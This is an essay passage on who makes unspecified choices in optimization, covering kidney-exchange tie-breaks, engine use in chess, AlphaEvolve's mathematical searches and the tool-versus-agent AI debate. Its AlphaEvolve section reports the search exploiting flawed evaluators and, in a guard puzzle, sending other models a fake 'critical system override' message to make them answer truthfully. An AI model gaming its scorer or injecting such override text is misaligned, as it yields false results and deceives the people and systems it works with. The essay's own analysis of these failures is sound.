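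Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange, and write that patients, donors and surgeons should have a say. Their method moves the choice between B and C from the search to the objective, but the preferences in that objective came from paid survey participants, not from the people running the exchange. It also leaves some ties, because two patients with the same profile get the same score and the solver still has to choose between them.

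### Lotteries over the best plans

The other remedy keeps the objective but chooses among the best plans by lottery, instead of taking whichever one the solver returns. Farnadi and colleagues listed the best plans for each pool and calculated the probability with which each should be chosen. One of their rules maximizes the lowest chance any patient has of a transplant. For pairs A, B and C, it guarantees A a transplant and chooses between B and C with a fair coin toss. The expected number of transplants stays at its maximum.

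Choosing among the best plans with equal probability favors patients who appear in many plans, as the twins do in the school example. Demeulemeester and colleagues tested several rules on the American pools from the earlier study. With 70 pairs, the equal-probability rule gave the worst-off patient less than 5% of the best achievable minimum chance in about 30 of 50 pools. The result is approximate because they capped the number of plans at 1,000. Another rule, random serial dictatorship, puts the patients in random order and goes down the list, keeping only the best plans that include each patient, if any remain. Under this rule, the worst-off patient's chance was at least 40% of the achievable maximum in every pool.

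None of this takes much computing. For 70 pairs, finding one best plan took 0.03 seconds on a laptop processor. Identifying the patients whose cases were open took about a second, and random serial dictatorship took another 0.05 seconds. The *leximin* rule, which raises the lowest chance as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on, took 1.7 seconds.

Chang and colleagues tested lotteries on real compatibility data from an American exchange, the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation. They drew 25 pools of 200 pairs and 10 unattached donors, and compared leximin with an ordinary solver run repeatedly. Leximin gave a one-in-five chance to pairs that the ordinary solver was almost certain to leave out. Shuffling the order of the variables and conditions before each run gave much of the same benefit.

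Demeulemeester and colleagues had found that shuffling did almost nothing for the worst-off patient, whose chance stayed below 5% of the achievable maximum in almost all of the 70-pair pools. The results are compatible because shuffling can spread chances across most of a pool and still leave one patient with almost none.

Chang and colleagues also simulated a program that receives new pairs every 30 days and allows only two-way swaps, with priorities based on US national policy. All the methods matched about 1,243 patient-donor pairs in total. But nine in ten of the matched pairs got their match within 11.1 months under the ordinary solver and within 10.4 months under either leximin or shuffling, about 20 days sooner. A pair that loses a tie stays in the pool and may lose again the next month if the solver keeps breaking ties the same way, which shuffling prevents it from doing.

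Lotteries can't help a patient who appears in no best plan. To give that patient a chance, the program has to allow plans with fewer transplants. Farnadi and colleagues found that in 70-pair pools, 98 to 99% of patients would appear in at least one plan if the program also allowed plans with one transplant fewer than the maximum. Whether that is worth losing a transplant is a question about the objective, which can't be settled by choosing a way to break ties.

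### Whether accepting any plan endorses the one returned

An administrator who asks for any plan with the most transplants permits every such plan, but as with the Linux null check, she endorses the result only if she knows roughly what she is permitting. A defender of the capability view can say that she agreed in advance to every such plan, so the one the solver returns is hers. The laws of demonic choice support this as far as correctness goes, since she asked for "B or C" and can't call B an error.

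The decision-maker may not really be indifferent between the optimal solutions, though Demeulemeester and colleagues explicitly assume she is. A solver has to treat equal scores as equal merit, but scores can also be equal because a committee couldn't agree, lacked the data, or thought it wrong to rank patients by age. The survey participants were far from indifferent between a light drinker of 30 and a heavy drinker of 70. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) note that people sometimes express indecision when given the option, for instance by choosing a coin flip, which language models rarely do. Someone who wants a coin flip has declined to rank the patients, but she still cares how the decision is made.

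Judging from the literature, I think the argument from indifference is weakest here, because someone who cares equally about two outcomes may still prefer one way of choosing between them over another.

 

An administrator may regard B and C as equal and still object to a rule that picks B every month. An objective that scores plans one at a time cannot capture that objection, because each plan is acceptable on its own and the objection is to the pattern across many plans.

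She also needs to know that the ties exist. A solver normally returns one plan and its score, without listing the excluded patients who would have received a kidney under another plan with the same score. An administrator who sees only "40 transplants, optimal" may reasonably believe that the medical facts excluded everyone else.

Both conditions can hold, as they do for the librarian who wants the full list of books, doesn't care about the order, and knows that it could be anything. An exchange committee could likewise learn how many cases are open and how the solver tends to settle them, and approve that tendency. It would then have endorsed the solver's rule, and B's transplant as a result of that rule. If it adopted a lottery instead, it would have endorsed the patients' chances, and neither the committee nor the solver's habits would have favored B over C.

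Defenders of the capability view can still reply that the committee could have specified a tie-break and is answerable for failing to. That is hard to dispute now that a fair lottery takes a couple of seconds. But a committee can be answerable for leaving a choice open without having made the choice. If C's patient asks why the program carried out 40 transplants and not 41, the committee can point to its objective and the solver's proof that 40 is the maximum. The reason B's patient got the kidney, however, may be only that B came first in a list.

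## Chess played with engines

Chess is a good place to ask who made a choice without also arguing about whether it was the right one, because the pick between two tied moves affects hardly anything outside the game. In kidney exchange, by contrast, a solver's pick between two tied plans determines who gets an organ.

A *chess engine* is a program that takes a position and returns the move it rates strongest. A traditional engine works like this:

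1. It lists the legal moves for the side whose turn it is.
2. It looks ahead from each one, through the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth.
3. It gives each position at the end of these lines a score, called the *evaluation*, in which +1 means roughly an extra pawn.
4. It works backward from these scores, assuming that each side picks whatever is best for itself.

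Suppose an engine playing White has two candidate moves. Black has two replies to the first, leading to evaluations of +3 and −0.5, and two replies to the second, leading to +0.4 and +0.2. Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so the first move is worth −0.5 and the second +0.2. The engine therefore plays the second. If it examines the second move first, it can reject the first move as soon as it finds the reply worth −0.5. This shortcut, *alpha-beta pruning*, lets engines look much further ahead in the same time.

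In chess, the rules supply the objective. Under the FIDE Laws of Chess (2023), each player aims to attack the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. The parent who asked for a week of dinners forgot to mention that one child had stopped eating meat. A chess player could leave out very little of this kind, perhaps only that a draw would be enough to win the tournament.

Several moves can still tie for best. With perfect play, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, so the acceptable set contains every move that keeps the best available result. In a level position, that can be most of the sensible moves. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* describes how older versions of the engine Fritz handled such positions. They often chose a strange move that no master would favor because, according to Frederic Friedel of Fritz's maker, ChessBase, they rated it "a millionth of a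 pawn better". ChessBase then added more chess knowledge to change which moves Fritz chose. Customers who made the same request as before got a different style of play, and probably few of them had grounds to complain.

### Advanced and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called Advanced Chess, in which each player had a PC running the chess software of his choice. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3 (Kasparov, 2010, *The Chess Master and the Computer*).

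Kasparov explains the result by saying that the computers canceled his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are little evidence, and neither man had much time to consult his computer. If Kasparov is right, part of his earlier 4–0 win came from the search he did in his head. Both players wanted to win both matches, but in the second Topalov no longer had to do all his own calculating.

In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Strong players with fairly weak laptops beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Two American amateurs running three computers at once won the tournament. Kasparov attributed their success to skill at "coaching" the machines to look very deeply into particular positions. He concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and to a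 strong human with a machine and a worse process.

This was one tournament, and Kasparov says little about what the process involved. But every team had the same goal, and the amateurs contributed by directing the search instead of leaving it all to the machine. That gives them a better claim to the resulting moves than wanting to win would.

### What a human adds now

Correspondence chess, where a game can last for years, is the best place to look for a human contribution today. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines, and the standard time limit on its server is 50 days for every ten moves, so every player has time to consult one.

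Until recently, a hard-working player could still find better moves than the software. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) gives an example from his own games. In one opening, a published book recommended that White castle on move 21, and the engines of the time also favored castling because it left White a pawn ahead. But the defender could then block the position and draw. Edwards instead moved a rook to steer toward a different endgame, which was winning, although the win was too many moves away for the engines to find.

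Engines that evaluate positions with neural networks have closed most of these gaps. Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship with just two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In another game from that final, he spent 37 moves forcing a black pawn one square forward. He thought he could force it to advance again, but only after more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw. He tried something else, but the game still ended in a draw. He suggests that such slow maneuvering may be the main hope remaining for humans.

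Of the 136 games in the next final, 126 were draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). The other ten were wins that resulted from the sudden death of a former champion, A. S. Dronov. The ten players who received those wins now share the world title. The other six finished behind them because they had drawn all their games, including those against Dronov. In the following final, 54% of the games had ended by August 2026, all of them in draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026).

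*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that around 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments now end in draws. Draws are also common between unaided humans, but less so. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), just under 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches had a winner, compared with about 2% of games in those correspondence tournaments.

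These figures show that the human contribution now decides few games, but they don't prove that humans add nothing. If chess is a draw when both sides play well, as most experts have long believed, a person could improve on an engine's moves without changing the results. A reader can't tell from a table full of draws which players analyzed for weeks and which forwarded the engine's first choice every time.

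Organizers have responded by changing the objective. Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, devised a scoring system that gives 5–0 for a win, 3–1 for a draw in which one side has more material left, and 2–2 for an equal draw. Ordinary scoring treats all draws alike, so a player in a drawn position has no reason to keep an extra pawn. Under Rutar's system the pawn is worth points, so many moves that used to be equally good no longer are. In a comment on Nickel's article, Rutar predicts that White will avoid lifeless openings, while another reader predicts that sacrifices will disappear. Nickel arranged a 78-game test with 13 strong players, due to start in November 2025.

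The ICCF (2026) rules also allow organizers to break ties by how well players predict their opponents' moves. Over an agreed stretch of the game, each player submits a guess with every move and gets a point if the opponent plays the guessed move. Where one move is clearly best, both sides' engines will find it and the guess is easy. Points are harder to earn in positions with several good moves, so the tie-break partly rewards knowing how the opponent, or the opponent's engine, chooses among them.

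### Two federations, two rules

FIDE's *Article 11* forbids players to use any notes, sources of information or advice during play, and its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) classify the deliberate use of an electronic device or any other such source during a game as cheating. The ICCF requires players to "decide their own moves" but lets them first consult engines, books, databases and any other publicly available source. It forbids them to discuss a game in progress with another person, except a teammate in a team event. Since January 2026, its rules have also explicitly required every rated event to allow computers.

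The same engine move can get one player banned and help another become a grandmaster. Frerichs (2026), in *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress 2026*, counts 841 new titles between April 2025 and May 2026, including 27 grandmaster titles.

FIDE's ban on engine help depends mainly on when the player gets the help. Its rules don't support reading its difference with the ICCF as a disagreement about whether the engine or the player made the move. FIDE lets an assistant move the pieces and press the clock for a player who can't move the pieces. It also places little weight on who first thought of a move, since an annex to the fair play rules limits the ban to data that comes from sources other than the player *during the game*. A grandmaster may therefore memorize twenty engine moves before a game and play them from memory, but looking up the twenty-first on a phone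 during the game is cheating, even though the engine found all twenty-one.

FIDE is protecting a contest over what two people can do at the board without help, which includes remembering what they prepared beforehand. Its Fair Play Commission speaks of an environment in which players feel safe "to show the best of their abilities". FIDE's online rules (2021) describe cheating, in general terms, as gaining an advantage that the rules of the game don't allow. By that definition, whether engine use is cheating depends on what the particular game is meant to test.

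The ICCF doesn't explain its rule where it states it, but the reason is probably that a ban on engines would be hard to enforce. Nobody can supervise people at home for two years. FIDE has cameras and arbiters for over-the-board games, but when statistics are the only evidence against a player, it requires a result about five standard deviations from what it would expect for the player's rating, which should happen by chance once in 3.5 million cases. A correspondence player who spends a week on a move will probably find a very good one, which would make such statistics harder to interpret.

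The words "publicly available" suggest that the ICCF also wants equal access, since anyone can download a strong engine but few people can get a grandmaster's help. The federation also forbids anyone to hold several accounts, "whether run manually and/or automatically", which limits each person to one entry.

Within those limits, the ICCF treats a move as the player's because the player committed to it. This is especially clear in its rules for postal games, where a slip of the pen is binding if it produces a legal move, so the player is answerable for a move nobody chose. Some people think this leaves too little of the game to the humans. One reader of Nickel's article complained that the computers are now playing each other and that correspondence chess is no longer necessary.

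### How much a few engine moves are worth

FIDE's rule would matter less if occasional help made little difference. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help*, measured the effect by simulating cheating with the engine Stockfish. He set two copies to a rating of 1500, about the level of a person who is past the beginner stage, and had them play each other. A full-strength copy, rated 3190 and stronger than the human world champion, chose a few of White's moves. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Without help, White averaged about 0.51.

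Keren tried three ways of timing the help and ran a million games for each setting:

| Engine moves allowed per game | At random moments | When the immediate gain is large enough | When waiting promises less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

For the middle method, the strong engine compares its own move with the moves the weak player would be likely to make. With one intervention available, it steps in when its move raises White's expected score by at least 0.205. The last method also considers what might come later. At each position *s*, it estimates the gain from helping now, U(*s*), and the best gain it can expect from holding back, V(*s*). It helps when

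U(*s*) ≥ V(*s*) + θ

where θ is a margin that Keren tuned by trial.

A single well-timed engine move helps more than five at random times, because at most moments the weak player's own move is nearly as good as the engine's. Keren also checked how well people use an advantage by comparing the weakened engine with human games on Lichess at about the same rating. The humans scored about 0.08 less on average from similar positions, so he estimates a realistic score of 0.63 with one well-timed move. This correction is rough, and he hasn't yet tested cheating between humans.

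A player who gets one move from an engine in a 40-move game still produces the other 39, or 97.5% of the moves. Like counting bits, counting moves doesn't show which ones mattered. It also leaves out part of the help, because in Keren's experiment the engine chose the moment as well as the move. Someone who sneaks one look at a phone has to guess when to look, and would probably gain less. A friend in the audience who coughs when the position is critical suggests no move but may still provide much of the benefit of the engine's timing, so FIDE's ban on "advice" sensibly covers such signals.

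### A move its player cannot explain

Suppose a correspondence player, Marta, asks her engine for a move and it proposes retreating her queen to a corner. She studies the position for an hour and can't see the point of the move. She submits it anyway, follows the engine for another fifteen moves and wins. A defender of the capability view could argue that Marta chose the retreat because she wanted to win and was willing to play whatever move would achieve that, and the retreat was that move.

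As it stands, this argument implies that nobody ever plays a bad move, because it treats wanting to play the winning move as enough to choose it. Marta's opponent also wanted to play whatever move wins, as do beginners who lose in four moves. A player can want to play the winning move without knowing which move it is.

The defender can improve the argument by adding that Marta, unlike the beginner, had a reliable way of getting what she wanted and used it. The two substitutions then give a fairly clear answer. If the retreat is the only winning move, any other engine strong enough to find a winning move will return it too. If Marta had wanted her opponent to win, say because he was her nephew, the engine would have proposed a different move. The move follows from her objective whichever search she uses, even though she doesn't understand it, just as the strange four-instruction program for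 the sign of a number followed from the request for the shortest one.

I think the capability view is right about the direction of the move in this case. But it would be a mistake to infer that Marta deserves the credit a grandmaster would get for finding the retreat at the board. Chess players all have the same objective, so supplying it can't be what earns the praise. They compete at finding moves, and the engine found this one. (Mathematicians have a version of this problem with proofs that AI finds.)

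If three different moves win, the engine's pick among them is an unspecified choice. Marta can endorse it more easily than the kidney exchange administrator could endorse a tie-break, because she knows what she is permitting and wants only the result. The choice between winning moves also leaves no one worse off, while a tie-break in the kidney exchange can mean that a patient like C loses out.

The harder problem is that Marta doesn't know that the move wins. Kasparov wrote that, for players who grew up with computers, a move is "simply good if it works and bad if it doesn't". In an interview quoted by Holodny (2017) in *Artificial intelligence and the interplay between machine learning and humans*, he said that people should accept that machines decide differently and look at the result. That is a reasonable way to judge a move after the game, but Marta has to commit to the move before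 there is a result, with only the engine's record to go on.

The engine's record is a good reason to trust it, and she did choose to trust it. But if she can't follow the engine's reasons, she can't tell its discoveries from its mistakes. Wiener had a similar worry about the checkers programs. Edwards could reject castling on move 21 because he understood why the extra pawn wouldn't win. A player who relied on the engine would have castled, drawn the game, and never learned that there had been a choice.

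A move can be a player's own even if they can't explain it, since strong players often rely on intuition. Kasparov describes a 1999 game, perhaps his best in a tournament, in which he sacrificed heavily for an attack. He saw the winning position fifteen moves ahead, but later analysis showed that he had missed a quicker win. Nobody concludes from this that the attack wasn't his. FIDE never asks players to justify their moves, and it wouldn't excuse someone for cheating with an engine because they fully understood its suggestion.

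Kasparov would still have his intuition on the next move, but if Marta's engine stopped working after the queen retreat, she would have a winning position and no idea how to win it. Keren's comparison gives some sense of how much this could hurt her result. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the weakened engines went on to average 0.81, and humans of similar rating only 0.64. Marta's win also depended on the engine for the next fifteen moves. If one of those moves had been a blunder, the ICCF would have recorded the loss as hers.

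## AI search against a score written by a person

A person who uses an AI search on a research problem usually has to write the objective, whereas chess players get theirs from the rules. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a system for such searches. The system uses Gemini, the company's language model, to write and rewrite computer programs, and keeps those that score well with an automatic evaluator. Google made it generally available in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

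Massalin's superoptimizer tried every possible program in turn. AlphaEvolve instead uses a language model to propose changes that a knowledgeable programmer might try, so it can work on programs hundreds of lines long.

### How the search works

Suppose a mathematician wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible, but with no triangle (three points all linked to each other) and no ring of four. A search with AlphaEvolve would go like this:

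1. The mathematician describes the problem in words, supplies a simple starting program, and writes the evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores its output. Here the score could be the number of links minus a penalty for each triangle or ring of four.
2. The language model receives some of the better programs so far and writes altered versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new version.
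4. The higher-scoring versions join the stock of programs, and the system returns to step 2.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the search selects programs both for their scores and to preserve variety in features such as length and complexity.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran the largest published test in mathematics, reported in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They mostly used what they call search mode, in which each evolving program searches for a network instead of building one directly. The program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best network found so far, and it is scored on the best network it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

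The mathematician chooses the problem, the score, the time limit and any advice in the prompt, while the system chooses how to search and which network to return.

### What the system found

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. For example, it arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central one; the previous record was 592. It also packed 11 cubes of side 1 into a cube of side 2.895, down from 2.912.

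Mathematicians took at most a few hours on average to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts in other fields worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and the scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Mathematicians probably had an easier time because many of their problems already come with a number to maximize.

On one inequality, the researchers also kept the evaluator the same and compared an expensive language model with a cheap one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but running it many times was the most economical way to beat the published record, costing a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. That second result is weak evidence about who made the choices, because the cheap model scored worse on the objective.

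Advice from users had a large effect on AlphaEvolve's results. In one problem, the goal is a long sequence of +1s and −1s whose running total stays between −2 and 2, whether one adds up every term, every second term, every third term, and so on. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. Without guidance, AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms before progress slowed. When the team suggested sequences with a particular multiplicative pattern, it reached 380 in the same time. The score had not changed, so the advice improved the search. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. Like the amateurs who won the freestyle chess tournament, these users helped guide the search as well as supplying a goal.

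AlphaEvolve's inductive bias shows in the form of its answers. For some classic inequalities the best function is a bell curve, and the language model proposed one almost at once, probably because it recognized the problem. An ordinary numerical optimizer would have returned a long list of numbers approximating the same curve. But when AlphaEvolve packed hexagons into a larger hexagon, it left the arrangement slightly asymmetric, which surprised the human who later refined it. The score measured only the size of the outer hexagon and any overlaps, so it did not favor symmetry.

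### Scores that rewarded the wrong result

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the evaluator. One case concerned the fewest triangles a large network can contain for a given share of all possible links. Mathematicians already knew the exact answer, which forms a curve, and the team wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. They asked for 100 lists of numbers, each encoding a network, without saying what the lists were for. The evaluator plotted each network as a point, with its share of links on the horizontal axis and its share of triangles on the vertical axis. It then joined neighboring points with straight lines and gave a better score for a smaller area underneath.

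AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under the true curve, which should be impossible. The true curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it, through combinations that no network can have. AlphaEvolve had spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. All 100 networks were legitimate, but the error was in the lines the evaluator drew between them. The team replaced those lines with ones that can never pass below the true curve, and the search then converged on the right answer.

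Both substitutions suggest that the exploit came from the written score. Correcting the score removed the exploit even though the search stayed the same. Replacing the search would probably not have removed it, because any strong search selects for higher scores. A stronger search may even do more harm. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a finding by Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often exploit such flaws more, "achieving higher proxy reward and lower true reward". AlphaEvolve could hardly have aimed at the intended problem, because it had not been told what that problem was.

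The capability view is therefore right that the direction came from people, but it came from what they wrote rather than what they wanted. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise argues that an AI agent has no inherent values, because people program its objectives, but that its incentives can still conflict with theirs, because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. The team caused the false result and would have been answerable for publishing it, but they never endorsed it.

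They noticed the error because they knew the right answer. On an open problem, an erroneously high score may look like a discovery. The first problem the team attempted was open, but an existing proof set an upper limit on correct scores. AlphaEvolve kept finding jagged functions that the evaluator integrated inaccurately and scored above the limit.

A surprising score can also mean that the people were wrong. In another problem, the team thought they knew exactly which pairs of numbers made a certain inequality about polynomials true. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out all the other pairs, but it could not rule out quite all of them. The team had overlooked the consequences of requiring each polynomial's roots to add up to zero. They proposed two corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

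An experiment with a logic puzzle better supports the gap-filling view. Three guards stand before doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and AlphaEvolve had to evolve a program to question them. It soon found a strategy that would win $110 every time against guards who followed the rules, but the strategy averaged only $83 because the models often made mistakes on its convoluted questions.

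Rewording the questions raised the average to $94. The language model inside AlphaEvolve then proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". The final program sent a guard a message saying that a "critical system override" had suspended the guard's personality and that it must now answer truthfully. This approach won $110 every time.

Here the system did have the rules of the puzzle, but the score counted only dollars. If honest wording could also have won $110 from those guards, the score left open whether to deceive them, and a search with a different inductive bias might have avoided it. Otherwise, a score that high required deception. Georgiev and colleagues report no honest program that did as well, but that doesn't prove none exists.

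People can also state two objectives without noticing that they differ. For a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve was prompted for a way to tile a square grid of any size with as few rectangles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The prompt influenced what the language model proposed, but programs survived based on their scores from an evaluator that tested only grids whose side is a perfect square, such as 2,025. AlphaEvolve's program was optimal for those grids, using 2,112 tiles on the 2,025 grid where an easy construction needs 4,048, but its results on other sizes were inconsistent.

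### Features the score leaves out

An evaluator can also correctly measure everything it names but omit something that matters. Suppose a school divides 12 hours a week among reading, math and music, and the value of each subject is the square root of its hours, so each extra hour adds less. The best plan gives every subject four hours, for a total value of 3 × √4 = 6. Now suppose the school runs a search to maximize the value of reading and math only. The search can then move every hour of music to another subject without lowering its score.

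| Reading, math, music (hours) | Score for reading and math | Value of all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

If the school starts with ten hours of music, the incomplete objective does some good at first. But the score keeps rising after the total value has peaked, and the search ends with no music at all. This is how the extreme values Russell warned about arise.

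Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results about this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world *s* lists the level of every feature the person cares about. Each feature *k* has a lowest possible level *b*ₖ. More of any feature raises the person's value, U(*s*), but also uses more of a limited resource, so that only states with C(*s*) ≤ 0 are feasible. The objective leaves out at least one feature and rises with each of the others. Their first theorem covers any search that settles on a final state *s*\*. For every omitted feature,

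*s*\*ₖ = *b*ₖ

The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum when the search finished, the search could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to increase a feature that the score includes. This would raise the score, so the search could not have finished.

This doesn't have to be a disaster. The school's loss is at most 1.10 compared with the best plan, and a school that began with 12 hours of reading and nothing else, worth 3.46, would gain from the incomplete objective. The second theorem says when the loss has no limit. It requires that, for every level of value *u*, the set

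{*s* : C(*s*) ≤ 0 and U(*s*) ≥ *u*}

is compact, which roughly means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than *u*. When this holds, full optimization of any fixed incomplete objective ends at or below *u*, whatever *u* is, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough.

The school example illustrates only the first theorem, because music can't fall below zero hours and losing all of it reduces value by a limited amount. Suppose instead that having almost none of a feature is ruinous, as with drinking water, and that value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts. Splitting the 12 units equally then gives a value of about 4.16. If the omitted feature gets 0.01 units and the other two split the rest equally, the value is −1.02. At 0.0001 units it is −5.63, and it falls without limit as the amount approaches zero.

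The conclusion holds for every search that fully optimizes the objective, so switching to another one wouldn't bring back the music lessons. The theorems don't apply if the features don't compete, for instance if one can improve without using up anything the others need. Stopping the search early can also avoid the loss, as the table shows. So can preventing the search from changing the omitted features, although that is hard when nobody has a list of them.

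The person can also keep revising the objective. Suppose the school starts from 1, 1 and 10 hours. In each round, it names only the subject where an extra hour would help most and the one where it would help least, and holds the third fixed. The first round gives 5.5, 1 and 5.5 hours, worth 5.69. The second gives 5.5, 3.25 and 3.25 hours, worth 5.95. Further rounds approach the ideal value of 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure reaches the best outcome under fairly standard assumptions about diminishing returns.

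Lawyers and economists know this approach from contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) notes that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Georgiev and colleagues did something similar when they rewrote their triangle score after seeing what the first version produced. They could afford to, because a bad set of networks hurts nobody. That may not be true of electricity grids, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) mentions as one area where the system can help. (Plans that act on the wider world raise further problems.)

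### Proofs that a computer checks

Some objectives in mathematics leave out very little that matters. If a mathematician wants to know whether a statement is true, any proof that a proof assistant such as Lean accepts will do, however strange or long. The AI still chooses among many valid proofs, but the theorem is true whichever one it chooses.

Georgiev and colleagues got this kind of certainty for one of their results. In a three-dimensional grid with *p* points along each side, where lines that leave one side re-enter at the opposite one, they wanted a small set of points that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

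¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛

points, for every prime *p* that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. A second AI system, Deep Think, wrote a proof of the formula, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and the team checked it by hand.

This resembles the guarantee that CompCert gives programmers and has the same limit: a proof establishes only the statement that someone wrote down. If a person translates a conjecture into Lean incorrectly, the search may return a valid proof of something uninteresting. A mathematician may also want to learn why a theorem is true, but a proof checker doesn't measure how well a proof explains that, so the search could return a valid proof that nobody understands.

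### Who gets the credit

Suppose three computer scientists publish a faster way to find the cheapest set of cables that connects every town in a region. They say in the paper that an AI model came up with the main ideas, and that their own work was checking and simplifying the proof.

The goal came from people, so on the capability view the direction of the search was human. But it would be odd to credit the three with the main ideas because they wanted the answer, when Marta's opponent earned no credit for wanting the winning move. A person can therefore supply the direction of a search without earning credit for what it finds. The authors checked the proof and put their names on the paper, so they would still be answerable for an error in it, which fits the asymmetry between credit and blame that Danaher and his colleagues describe.

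The share of the work done by people varies from result to result. In one problem Georgiev and colleagues studied, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction built from complicated surfaces. The team simplified it by hand and found a better one, which Tao developed in a separate paper. In another problem, the system's examples directly inspired one half of a theorem, while the team guessed the other half and proved it with existing methods. Their paper has four human authors and describes AlphaEvolve's contribution to each problem, which is more informative than listing the system as an author would be.

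Newer systems also set some of the direction of the search. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes an automated workflow that chooses and revises its own intermediate questions as it works toward a theorem. The workflow proved a 2014 conjecture by Le Gall about random networks of triangles and made progress on a 1970 conjecture by Grad. Runs without the workflow achieved neither result, but they also differed in operating conditions, so the comparison can't show that choosing the questions made the difference.

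Samuel would have called the intermediate questions subsidiary intentions, derived from the goal a person supplied. That fairly describes a question that matters only as a step toward the theorem. But mathematicians often find an intermediate result more useful than the theorem it was meant to prove. If that happens here, the person who set the target will have supplied neither the question nor its answer. The workflow records how its goals changed, so a reader could at least check where the question came from.

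## Route planners, strategic plans and the tool AI debate

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) argued that people could take their time checking plans from even a very powerful AI, because nothing would happen until someone acted on them. Karnofsky helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell and was explaining why it wouldn't recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His model of a safer system was Google Maps. As he understood it, the software considers several routes, scores them on factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best. The driver can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

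Karnofsky called such a system a *tool* and contrasted it with an *agent*. Both first use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would do best on some measure. A tool then describes that action, its likely consequences and the main alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought that in nearly all software, programmers could write the describing step without the acting step. He accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

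This applies the capability view to strategy and fixes one of its weak points, because a tool lets people see an unspecified choice before it takes effect.

### What the search adds to a route

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued, among other points, that even a route depends on the algorithm that finds it. A standard algorithm is A* search. For each place it has reached, it adds the minutes driven so far to an optimistic guess at the minutes remaining, and it always explores onward from the place with the lowest total. Programmers can often speed up the search by multiplying the guess. If they double it, the resulting route may take up to twice as long as the best one.

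Suppose a driver can cross a town by the bridge or by the ring road:

| | Bridge | Ring road |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to get there | 4 | 5 |
| Optimistic guess at the rest | 6 | 3 |
| True minutes for the rest | 6 | 6 |
| *True length of the trip* | 10 | 11 |
| Total in plain A* | 4 + 6 = 10 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Total with the guess doubled | 4 + 12 = 16 | 5 + 6 = 11 |

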